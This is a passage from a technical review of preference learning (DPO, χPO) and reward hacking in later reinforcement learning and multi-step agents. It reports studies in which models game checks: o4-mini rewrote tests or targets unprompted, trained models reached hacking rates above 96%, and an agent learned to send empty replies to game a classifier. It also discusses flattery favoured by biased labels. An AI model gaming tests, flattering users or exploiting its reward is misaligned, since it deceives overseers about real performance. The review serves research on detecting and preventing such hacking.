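All these guarantees define the true reward as the one the labels follow, apart from random error. If labellers consistently overvalue flattery, then flattery counts as valuable in the theorems. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the combination of statistical errors and wrongly specified rewards to future research.

In the earlier example, labellers score a flattering answer 0.1 higher than a better, honest one. If the two answers start out equally likely, both are well covered, so a pessimistic method would discount neither much. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO would raise the flattering answer's probability to about 73%. χPO, which has a stricter penalty, would still raise it to about 62%.

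The other methods don't correct a bias toward flattery in the preference data either. Flattering answers win more comparisons than they lose, so the supervised term trains the model to imitate them more often than honest ones. PEPO trains its policies on subsets that all contain the same bias, so the policies agree on the wrong answer. A family of reward models could help if one of them had learned from unbiased labels, but the developer would have to get those labels from another source.

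More labels from the same people can make the result worse. The best guarantee comes from reducing $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, because more data leave less uncertainty. With 100 times as many comparisons, $\beta$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and χPO gives the flattering answer more than 99.9% of the probability.

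## What fixed data pass on to later reinforcement learning

Many developers take the policy that offline training produces and train it further with reinforcement learning, where it can again try new responses. The offline loss no longer applies at that point, so any protection it gave can remain only in the policy itself, mainly in how rarely the policy produces an exploit.

### The preference stage in current recipes

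*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the typical modern recipe as supervised training on demonstrations, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) and *OLMo-Detect* (2026), whose models follow the Tülu 3 recipe, give the same order. In the last stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, a program checks each response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, and the policy gets a reward only if the check succeeds.

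Some developers skip training on offline preferences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained on demonstrations and then directly with reinforcement learning. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe has a preference stage, but its developers used online training with a reward model instead of DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses. During training, they used only the prompts from HH-RLHF, not its labels.

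*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in detail how the developers of this open model family trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 2.25 million demonstrations, then on 200,000 preference pairs, and then by reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The preferred response in each pair always came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so nobody compared the two. More supervised training on the larger model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the contrast between those responses and the smaller model's still improved it. The developers had found that stopping early mattered, so they made one pass over the pairs and tuned the size of the dataset.

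Olmo 3 removed the KL penalty for the reinforcement-learning stage and reports that this allows larger changes to the policy without causing overoptimization. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back toward the DPO-trained model. The first release had 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and Olmo 3.1 continued the same run to 2,300.

| Benchmark | Demonstrations | DPO | 750 RL steps | 2,300 RL steps |
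|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged answers) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.5 points, and the longer reinforcement-learning run erased the whole gain. Repeated evaluations of one model typically differ by little more than a point, so the drop isn't noise. Over the same steps, the IFBench score doubled. Reinforcement learning rewarded the policy for satisfying constraints that a program could check, whether or not the rest of the answer was good. A policy that hacked those checks could produce this pattern. But about a fifth of the prompts rewarded answer quality as scored by another model, and the policy may instead have specialized in mathematics and instruction following.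 The 7-billion-parameter version gained slightly on AlpacaEval 2 during reinforcement learning, from 50.6 to 52.1.

The developers found that reinforcement learning brought larger improvements when it started from the DPO-trained policy than when it directly followed training on demonstrations. This finding is about ability, but a policy that learns faster from a reward may also learn to exploit it faster. To distinguish real improvement from exploitation, researchers need a task where they can measure the true reward exactly.

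### 187 hacks among 15,599 demonstrations

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from the Countdown numbers game. The model must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test that checks the solution, and it returns edited versions of both. The model can cheat by changing the target to something it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which the main training runs never use, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

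OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 demonstrations. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had asked it to. The researchers followed common practice and kept all 15,599 demonstrations that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 187, were hacks. Such a filter removes honest failures but can't remove successful hacks, because they also pass the test.

Without these demonstrations, six of the eight small open models tested did not learn to hack during reinforcement learning on the proxy reward. The researchers then trained the resistant models on the demonstrations for five epochs before running the same reinforcement learning. At the start, the models still almost never hacked. Within 100 steps, several began to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Their true reward fell as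 hacking spread, so they gave up correct solutions they could previously find.

A rough calculation shows how so few examples could matter. The policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems per update. If it hacked at the demonstrations' rate of 1.2%, about three of those 256 answers would be hacks. If its natural rate were one in a million, a whole run of about 160,000 answers would most likely contain none, and reinforcement learning can't reward a response that never appears. A few demonstrations can therefore remove the protection that comes from an exploit being rare.

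Once hacks appear, training reinforces them most on problems the policy can't yet solve honestly, which is also where o4-mini had cheated. Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO, which rewards each answer by comparing its score with the average for the same problem. If seven honest attempts fail and one answer passes by rewriting the test, the hack scores 7/8 above the average and the honest attempts 1/8 below it. If all eight answers pass, none gains an advantage. A rewritten test passes almost every time, so hacks keep their advantage until honest attempts succeed as often.

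Some models still had low hacking rates after training on the contaminated demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether a higher proportion of hacks would change this, the researchers fixed the dataset at 2,000 demonstrations and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B then reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every proportion, and sooner at the higher ones. The 5% dataset contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the 187 in the earlier dataset, so the proportion of hacks evidently mattered more than the number. However, the smaller dataset also gave the model less practice at honest solutions.

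The results for Qwen2.5-3B suggest that honest demonstrations can protect a model. It was one of the two models that learned to hack without any demonstrations, and its hacking rate ended at about 60%. After training on the dataset with 5% hacks, its rate levelled off at about 19%, and after training on datasets with more hacks, it reached roughly 45% to 52%. The researchers don't draw this comparison, and the 60% figure comes from a final evaluation rather than a training curve, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

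### Removing the hacks first

The most useful result for developers came from an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the researchers removed every hack from the demonstrations, repeated the supervised training and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Using the loophole would still have raised the proxy reward, but the policy apparently never produced the hack often enough to learn it.

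This was a single model that hadn't hacked on its own. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B discovered an exploit without a demonstration, so clean data might only delay hacking for that model. Clean data might also only delay hacking in longer runs, because a policy that writes more answers has more chances to produce a rare exploit.

Filtering also requires knowing which demonstrations are hacks. In Countdown-Code, a program can find them by checking each expression once against the original problem. The alternative is to penalize hacks during reinforcement learning, which kept hacking below 20% while true reward recovered. This requires a working detector throughout the run, though in this task the detector only has to compare the returned files with the originals. Adding instructions not to touch the test also suppressed hacking but damaged honest performance, and the stricter wording reduced true reward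 to zero.

Hacking also spread to tasks with no such demonstrations. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers showed the models a few tests and hid the rest. They counted a solution as a hack if it copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer chosen to pass them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Copying test values differs from rewriting the test, so the models seem to have learned a general tendency to exploit checks. A small OpenAI model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial. On the harder LeetCode problems, rates after training were only 10% to 14%.

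The offline data in this experiment consisted only of demonstrations. Preference pairs could pass on the same habit if the labels came from a test, because a hack that passed would be preferred to an honest attempt that failed. Preference pairs could also mark hacks as the rejected responses, which demonstrations cannot do. Khalifa and colleagues tested neither case.

### Honest answers that still taught hacking

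Removing every hack may not be enough if the remaining responses carry traces of how they were produced. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the only way to pass them all was to add a special case for it, which counted as a hack.

The researchers instructed the model to write solutions that passed the tests, even if this took special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled up to ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, used a language model to remove any remaining hacks, and then checked the solutions by hand, which caught two or three more. The final dataset had 146 honest examples.

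They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways. When the instruction to pass the tests stayed in the prompt, the model hacked less afterwards, as one would expect. When they deleted the instruction but left the responses unchanged, the model hacked more than before on new problems of the same kind.

Azarbal and colleagues trace the increase to the reasoning before each answer. In half of these passages the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In one passage, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the faulty test but then wrote the correct program. Supervised training raises the probability of every token, including those about working around the test. If the instruction is in the prompt, the model can learn to reason this way when told to, but without the instruction it learns to do so unprompted,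 and some of that reasoning ends in a hack.

Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible sign of it. This works best when both models come from the same base model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, hacking still ended up higher than after training with the instruction left in place. The effect therefore can't be purely subliminal, although some subliminal transfer may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

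Some readers suggested training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would be a more direct test. The researchers agreed but hadn't tried it. One reader also predicted that much longer training on the same examples would eventually lower the hacking rate, since every example ends honestly. If so, the harm would be limited to short runs. The researchers didn't report testing different run lengths, and they didn't put the trained model through reinforcement learning.

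They also think this mechanism almost certainly isn't why leading models hack today. But the procedure resembles a common one, in which developers use a detailed prompt to get better responses from a model and then train on those responses without the prompt, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were always there. If any part of the prompt encourages passing checks at all costs, the model can learn that too.

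### What a filter has to catch

The clean run in Countdown-Code suggests that filtering by true outcome is enough. The perfect-labels experiment seems to contradict this, but the problem there came from changing the prompt after the examples were generated. Khalifa and colleagues used the same task prompt to generate the demonstrations and to train on them, and honest examples also reduced hacking for Azarbal and colleagues when the prompt stayed the same. A developer should therefore check answers against the true goal, and either keep the prompt that produced them or look for reasoning that made sense only under that prompt.

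According to the subtitle of *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), hacking harmless tasks "generalizes to misaligned behavior" in language models. A filter for dangerous content would keep examples of these hacks, because nothing in them is dangerous. The developer would have to remove them for being hacks, even when they did no damage.

That experiment used a far higher share of hacks than a developer would meet by accident. Khalifa and colleagues point out that most of its demonstrations were hacks the researchers had deliberately selected, whereas o4-mini's 1.2% arose unprompted. The experiment can show what a model might learn from hacks, but it provides little evidence of how much a few stray examples would teach it. In Countdown-Code, the stray examples had almost no visible effect until reinforcement learning began, so a developer who tested the model after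 supervised training would have found nothing wrong.

### Does a tighter offline constraint backfire?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a more tightly constrained offline policy is a less safe starting point for later training. This is the opposite of what we would expect if later training exploits whatever the offline policy makes likely. They trained Qwen3-14B by DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$, then trained each version online on GSM8K mathematics problems. The online reward was the average score of three small reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback. The true reward was the share of correct answers.

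They measured hacking by the gap between the two rewards, each divided by the size of its own starting value:

$$G(t)=\frac{r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(t)}{|r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(0)|+\varepsilon}-\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(t)}{|r_{\mathrm{true}}(0)|+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive gap means that the proxy has grown more than the true reward, relative to where each began. Cumulative damage is the area under the positive parts of this curve.

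| Offline $\beta$ | Cumulative damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the pattern to a loss of variety. They argue that a high $\beta$ concentrates the policy on a narrow set of responses, that the reward models disagree more about these responses, and that online training exploits the disagreement. They recommend a moderate $\beta$ and estimate its limit at about 1.08 from a curve fitted to the three results.

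The evidence is too weak to support this. If $\beta$ had no effect, three results would still be in increasing order one time in six, yet the paper gives a p-value below 0.05. The fitted curve passes exactly through the three points, but with three adjustable constants it would do so for almost any increasing results. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect fit is not evidence for the curve's shape, but the recommended limit depends on that shape.

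The runs also differed in their online penalties. The strength of the penalty was proportional to the same $\beta$, so for a given amount of drift the most constrained run had a penalty 7.7 times as strong as the least constrained one. Each penalty also held the policy near its own DPO checkpoint instead of a common reference. A stronger penalty would normally be expected to reduce hacking, so it doesn't explain the result away. But because the online penalties differed, the difference in hacking can't be attributed to the offline stage.

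The measurements don't support the proposed mechanism either. Entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three DPO checkpoints. During online training, it rose slightly in the most constrained policy and fell slightly in the least constrained one. The most constrained policy's responses were also closer to the reward models' training data, not further away as originally proposed.

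Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy never rises as $\beta$ increases, but the proof in their appendix reaches the opposite conclusion. The appendix is right when the reference policy gives every response equal probability. With two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the best policy's entropy rises from 0.58 nats at $\beta=1$ to 0.67 at $\beta=2.379$, because a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to an even split. For other reference policies, the direction depends on the reward, so neither claim holds in general. If the reference gives one response 90% probability and the reward favours the other by 1, entropy falls from 0.54 to 0.41 nats over the same range of $\beta$.

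The most serious problem is the measure itself. The gap was negative for most of the online training, which by this definition means that the true reward had usually grown more than the proxy. Sahoo and colleagues interpret the negative gap as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance, which is the opposite of what their formula implies. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3 million. Dividing by a starting value near zero could produce such a number. If none of the sampled answers was correct at the first measurement, the denominator would be about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, and a later accuracy of 36% would be enough to bring the gap to −3 million. In that case, the model would have improved at mathematics, but the cumulative damage would not reflect the improvement because it includes only positive gaps.

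Even a sound version of this result would apply only to DPO's $\beta$. The lowest value tested was three times the common default of 0.1, so the experiment doesn't cover the loosely constrained runs in which offline overoptimization was worst. It also doesn't cover pessimistic objectives such as χPO.

### Designing a better test

A convincing experiment would start every run from the same model and vary only the offline stage, keeping the online reward, the penalty and the penalty's reference policy the same. Researchers could then repeat each offline setting with several fixed online penalties to learn whether the penalty matters too. In their appendices, Sahoo and colleagues call for at least three random seeds and at least five to eight values of $\beta$ spanning two orders of magnitude. With five values, the results would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling in increasing order by luck.

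The comparison also needs runs without a preference stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has a suitable design, although its subject is different. It compares models trained only on demonstrations with models then trained with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. For reward hacking, the useful comparison is between GRPO straight after demonstrations and GRPO after DPO. If the policy hacks less when DPO comes first, the offline stage has protected it against hacking.

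Countdown-Code would be a better setting than GSM8K with a chat reward model, because it has a known loophole and an exact true reward. Researchers could build versions of the preference file with no hacks, with a small share of the hacks preferred, or with every hack rejected. They should plot the proxy and true rewards separately on held-out problems, without dividing by the starting values, and record how often each policy hacks before online training, using enough samples to detect rates well below 1%. With 1,000 samples, a hack that occurs in one of every 1,000 responses on average would be missed about 37% of the time.

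The online stage should be long. Olmo 3's scores on judged answers were still 5 points above their pre-DPO level after 750 steps but had lost the whole gain by step 2,300, so a short run could make a delay look like lasting protection. If the policies with and without DPO eventually hack at the same rate, the offline stage has only postponed the problem. If the DPO-trained policy keeps producing occasional hacks but they don't become more frequent, their rarity alone doesn't explain the lack of growth.

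## Whether longer tasks weaken the protection

Most of the experiments so far scored a single response, such as a summary or the answer to a question. An agent that searches the web or edits a program takes many actions in a row, and one unusual action can lead it into situations that the dataset doesn't cover.

Small risks add up over many steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of leaving familiar situations at each step, it has a $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. In a test of single steps, the same agent would stay in familiar situations 99% of the time.

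Small preferences multiply in a similar way. Suppose training makes each action in a 100-step sequence 1.05 times as likely as under the reference policy. The whole sequence then becomes $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, times as likely. If that sequence is an exploit that the reference policy would carry out once in 10,000 attempts, the trained policy would carry it out in about 1.3% of attempts. To keep a 100-step sequence within a quantilizer's tenfold cap, the ratio at each step could be no more than about 1.023.

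Neither calculation shows that harm will follow. An agent that soon returns to familiar situations may lose little, and the factor of 131 applies only if training favours the same sequence at every step. But the number of steps also depends on how well the agent is doing. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) describes a model that attempted the same task twice in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, succeeding in 14 turns and failing after 50. If the chance of leaving familiar situations is 1% per turn, the total chance is 13% in the short attempt and 39% in the long one.

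### Errors that compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how much this can harm a policy trained to imitate an expert. Suppose the policy chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits, and each wrong action has a cost of 1. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Over a task of $T$ steps, the expected cost in that case is about $\epsilon T^2/2$, and their general bound on the extra cost is $T^2\epsilon$.

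With $\epsilon=0.001$, a policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 steps if its mistakes didn't affect later steps. In the worst case, it makes about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the worst case to about 18.8, nearly four times as many.

The bound requires only that each step's cost is between 0 and 1 and that $\epsilon$ is at least the policy's rate of disagreement with the expert in situations the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length. They also show that it grows only in proportion to length if the policy's error rate is low in the situations it reaches itself and the expert can recover from any single wrong action at a cost of at most $u$. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$,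 which is 0.3 for 100 steps with $u=3$ and $\epsilon=0.001$. A wrong click on a website may take an agent two or three steps to undo, but deleting the only copy of a file can ruin the rest of the task.

Their algorithm, DAgger, works toward the first condition by collecting new labels. The policy acts, the expert labels the right action in every situation the policy reached, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far. This is an early form of the fresh-label remedy. According to the theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

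### When imitation error need not grow

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation from a fixed dataset can avoid quadratic growth if the loss is the negative log-probability of the expert's actions. This is also the standard loss for training language models on demonstrations.

Their proof considers whole attempts at the task instead of single steps. It assumes an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert anywhere in the task. If the total reward can vary by at most $R$, the policy loses at most $R\rho$. The value of $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the policy is acting, because both reach the same situations until they first disagree. If $\rho$ is low on the expert's recordings, it is therefore also low when the policy acts.

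Training on $n$ recordings with this loss keeps $\rho$ small. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward lost relative to the expert is at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. With a million possible policies, $\delta=0.05$, 10,000 recordings and a total reward between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.014, whether the task takes 10 steps or 1,000. If each step can earn a reward of 1, then $R$ is the length of the task, and the limit for 100 steps is 1.4 out of 100.

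Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds. An error rate of 0.1% per step can produce mistakes in nearly 10% of 100-step attempts if the mistakes fall in different attempts. Foster and colleagues add a direct limit on the share of attempts that contain any mistake.

The result requires that the network be able to reproduce the expert exactly. The amount of data the network needs also depends on how reward accumulates and on whether the same weights choose the action at every step, as in a language model. The table shows how the number of recordings needed for a fixed accuracy grows with task length.

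| Expert and policy | Limited total reward | Reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared weights | No growth | Proportional to length |
| Deterministic expert, separate weights for each step | Proportional to length | Proportional to length squared |
| Random expert, shared weights | No growth | Up to length squared |

In the last case, the lost reward grows only in proportion to length if no single action changes the expected total reward by much. If the network can match the expert only approximately, the result depends on how one measures the mismatch. A small rate of disagreement per step can again reduce the reward by an amount that grows with length, but a small $\chi^2$ divergence between the distributions of whole attempts does not.

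Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by giving the imitator the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game BeamRider, and increased it only mildly in a driving task. In a language task, where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length. The researchers attribute this to the expert becoming more complex as the strings got longer.

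Language-model agents' tasks are probably more like the bracket task than the walking robot task, because a long programming job usually requires more skill as well as more steps. Developers also often train small models on recordings of much larger ones, and a small model may be unable to reproduce what the larger model did.

The guarantee also covers only demonstrations. It holds for any reward within the range $R$ because the policy stays close to the expert regardless of the reward. A low DPO loss does not limit the policy in a comparable way, since it leaves the probabilities of unseen responses largely unconstrained. The result therefore supports fixed demonstrations more strongly than fixed comparisons.

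### A small KL and a silent teacher

Developers often limit reinforcement learning by penalizing the policy's KL divergence from a model that imitates people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can stay within a tight KL limit and still do things those people would never do.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take a certain action, the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%, and the trained policy copies the imitator exactly. The people's divergence from the imitator is 0.005 nats, and the policy's divergence from it is zero. But the policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do. Training an imitator on human data makes only the first of these three divergences small.

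Unfamiliar situations widen the gap. Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized imitator that considers every computable rule for how people might behave and gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. Every rule that fits the data has a variant that behaves identically until some new event and then maximizes reward, so data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the variant's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, the imitator gives it about $2^{-\Delta}$ times as much weight. A policy can therefore switch to the variant's behaviour while adding only about $\Delta$ bits to its KL, or about 14 nats for $\Delta=20$.

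The policy adds this divergence only once, however long it continues afterwards. Over 1,000 steps, 14 nats averages only 0.014 nats per step, which looks like close imitation. More human data helps very slowly, because there is nearly always some event that is simple to describe but has not happened yet.

The theorem assumes an imitator that nobody can compute and an agent that can find a nearly optimal policy. It implies danger only if getting nearly maximal reward is bad, as it would be if the agent had to take control of its reward signal to do so.

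Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, then a strong open model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. A classifier rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Each chat lasted 256 tokens, and the researchers designed the agent's policy so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats.

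With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then often sent empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of this budget on its first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the chat. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same behaviour with moderate success.

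GPT-3.5-turbo rated the unmodified model's chats better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data shows a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the human data if they are right.

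Lengthening the chats while keeping the total KL budget the same lowered the KL per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A developer who watched only KL per token would have thought the policy was staying closer to the original model.

The agent learned to stay silent by trying it during online training. The theorem shows only which policies a KL limit allows, not which ones an offline run will find. But a small KL measured after an offline run would be weak evidence that the policy is safe over a long task. The researchers say that their models were too weak to test the full theorem. In particular, the experiment doesn't show that strategies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple.

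Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the demonstrator assigns to it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of those accounts is correct, a policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. PEPO works similarly but never asks for help. Nobody has a practical version of the full proposal. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

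### A safe horizon for world models

Some agents plan with a *world model*, a learned prediction of how the environment will respond to each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls such a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the reverse of their true order. This definition adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking and is just as strict. Practically every imperfect model is exploitable over any broad set of policies.

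The paper therefore also considers only disagreements larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon$, where the model favours one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and reality favours the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ now be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and real probabilities. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, no such disagreement can occur as long as the planning horizon is at most

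$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where the weight given to reward is multiplied by $\gamma$ at each successive step. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model 100 times as accurate extends it to only 101 steps.

Solving the formula for $\varepsilon$ shows how the largest possible disagreement grows with the horizon. With a prediction error of 0.01, it is about 0.8 out of a maximum total reward of 10 at a horizon of 10, and about 50 out of 100 at a horizon of 100. The growth is roughly quadratic at first, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound. These are worst cases, and a particular model may do much better.

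The result applies directly only to planning or training inside a learned model, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Training an agent against a simulated user or website is similar, but $\delta$ would be hard to measure because it depends on the simulator's worst error anywhere. DPO has no world model, so the formula is only an analogy for ordinary preference learning.

The safe horizon also assumes that the reward is correct. The paper proves that every exploitable model corresponds to a case of reward hacking in the real environment, but not every case of reward hacking corresponds to an exploitable model. A policy can hack a bad reward even if its predictions of the environment are perfect, so planning within the safe horizon does not correct for biased labels.

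### Agents trained on fixed preferences

Several research groups have trained multi-step agents offline on fixed comparisons. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) reports that they often build these comparisons from success rates or other feedback from the environment. If researchers also judge the agent by the same feedback, they can't tell a real success from an exploit.

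In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained agents for ALFWorld, the online-shopping simulation WebShop, and the database-query task InterCode-SQL. They first trained each agent on GPT-4o's demonstrations. The agent then explored the environment once to produce worse attempts to compare with the demonstrations, and all later training was offline. The figures below are success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

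| Training | ALFWorld, unseen settings | WebShop | InterCode-SQL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstrations only | 73.6% | 31.8% | 65.2% |
| Comparing whole attempts | 77.9% | 33.2% | 67.0% |
| Comparing from single steps | 78.1% | 33.7% | 67.2% |
| Adding comparisons of sub-tasks | 84.1% | 35.2% | 68.5% |

Fixed preferences therefore helped on all three tasks. The last row is the researchers' own method, which also compares short groups of actions with a common purpose, such as walking to the fridge, opening it and taking an apple. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes comparisons of whole attempts as coarse supervision, but judgments of smaller pieces can be noisy. Gao, Sun and colleagues estimated the value of each group from only five trial continuations, which gives a standard error of about 22 percentage points if the true chance of success is 50%.

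The experiment doesn't separate hacking from ordinary failure. The environment's final reward determined which attempts could be the worse one in a pair, and it was also used to score the finished agent. An agent that learned to fool this reward would have scored higher. The main results also group tasks by type, not by number of steps. The smaller model's gains late in training were largest on harder types, such as cleaning an object or fetching two objects, but this doesn't isolate the effect of length.

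Length can distort DPO in another way, because a trajectory's implicit reward is a sum over all its steps. In the ALFWorld example, the successful attempt took 14 turns and the failed one took 50. Making each turn of the success 0.1 nats more likely widens the gap between the log-ratios by 1.4 nats, while making each turn of the failure 0.1 nats less likely widens it by 5 nats. Training could therefore fit the label mostly by making the long failure less likely, including any sensible actions in it. According to *Agentic-DPO* (2026), a method called DMPO adjusts the DPO loss for trajectory length.

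*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring true success separately. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter web-research agent on 33,000 demonstrations and then, with DPO, on 21,000 pairs of its own attempts. Their questions took a larger model 11.2 tool calls on average to answer. A language model scored the agent's attempts for consistency, accuracy and overall quality, and the researchers paired the two best attempts at each question with the two worst. They then tested the agent on six outside benchmarks, where another model-based check compared its answers with known ones.

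DPO raised the score on all six by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points, which is evidence that the evaluator's labels improved real performance on tasks of moderate length. But comparing scores before and after training can't show whether the evaluator's approval rose faster than accuracy, or whether accuracy had peaked earlier in the run.

Zhou and colleagues saved money by avoiding online training, which cost about $350 in search fees for 50 steps in their trial. Avoiding it may also have limited their agent. In their results on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese web-search benchmark, reinforcement learning raised one 30-billion-parameter agent's score from 28.3 to 44.1, although a 9-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

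The source of the preferred actions may matter as much as the length of the task. *Agentic-DPO* starts from situations in expert recordings, samples one action from the student at each, and trains without running the environment. This can correct the student's first mistake, but the data contain no examples of what to do after it. The pairs that Gao, Sun and colleagues used have a similar gap, because the preferred side always comes from the expert. Zhou and colleagues' agent learned from its own best attempts, some of which may include recovering from a mistake. By Ross and colleagues' argument, such examples should matter more as tasks get longer, but none of these studies tests this.

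None of them measures how hacking changes with task length either. A suitable test would record separately whether an agent passes the check and whether it solves the problem, as Khalifa and colleagues do. It would vary the number of steps while keeping the loophole and the difficulty of each step the same.
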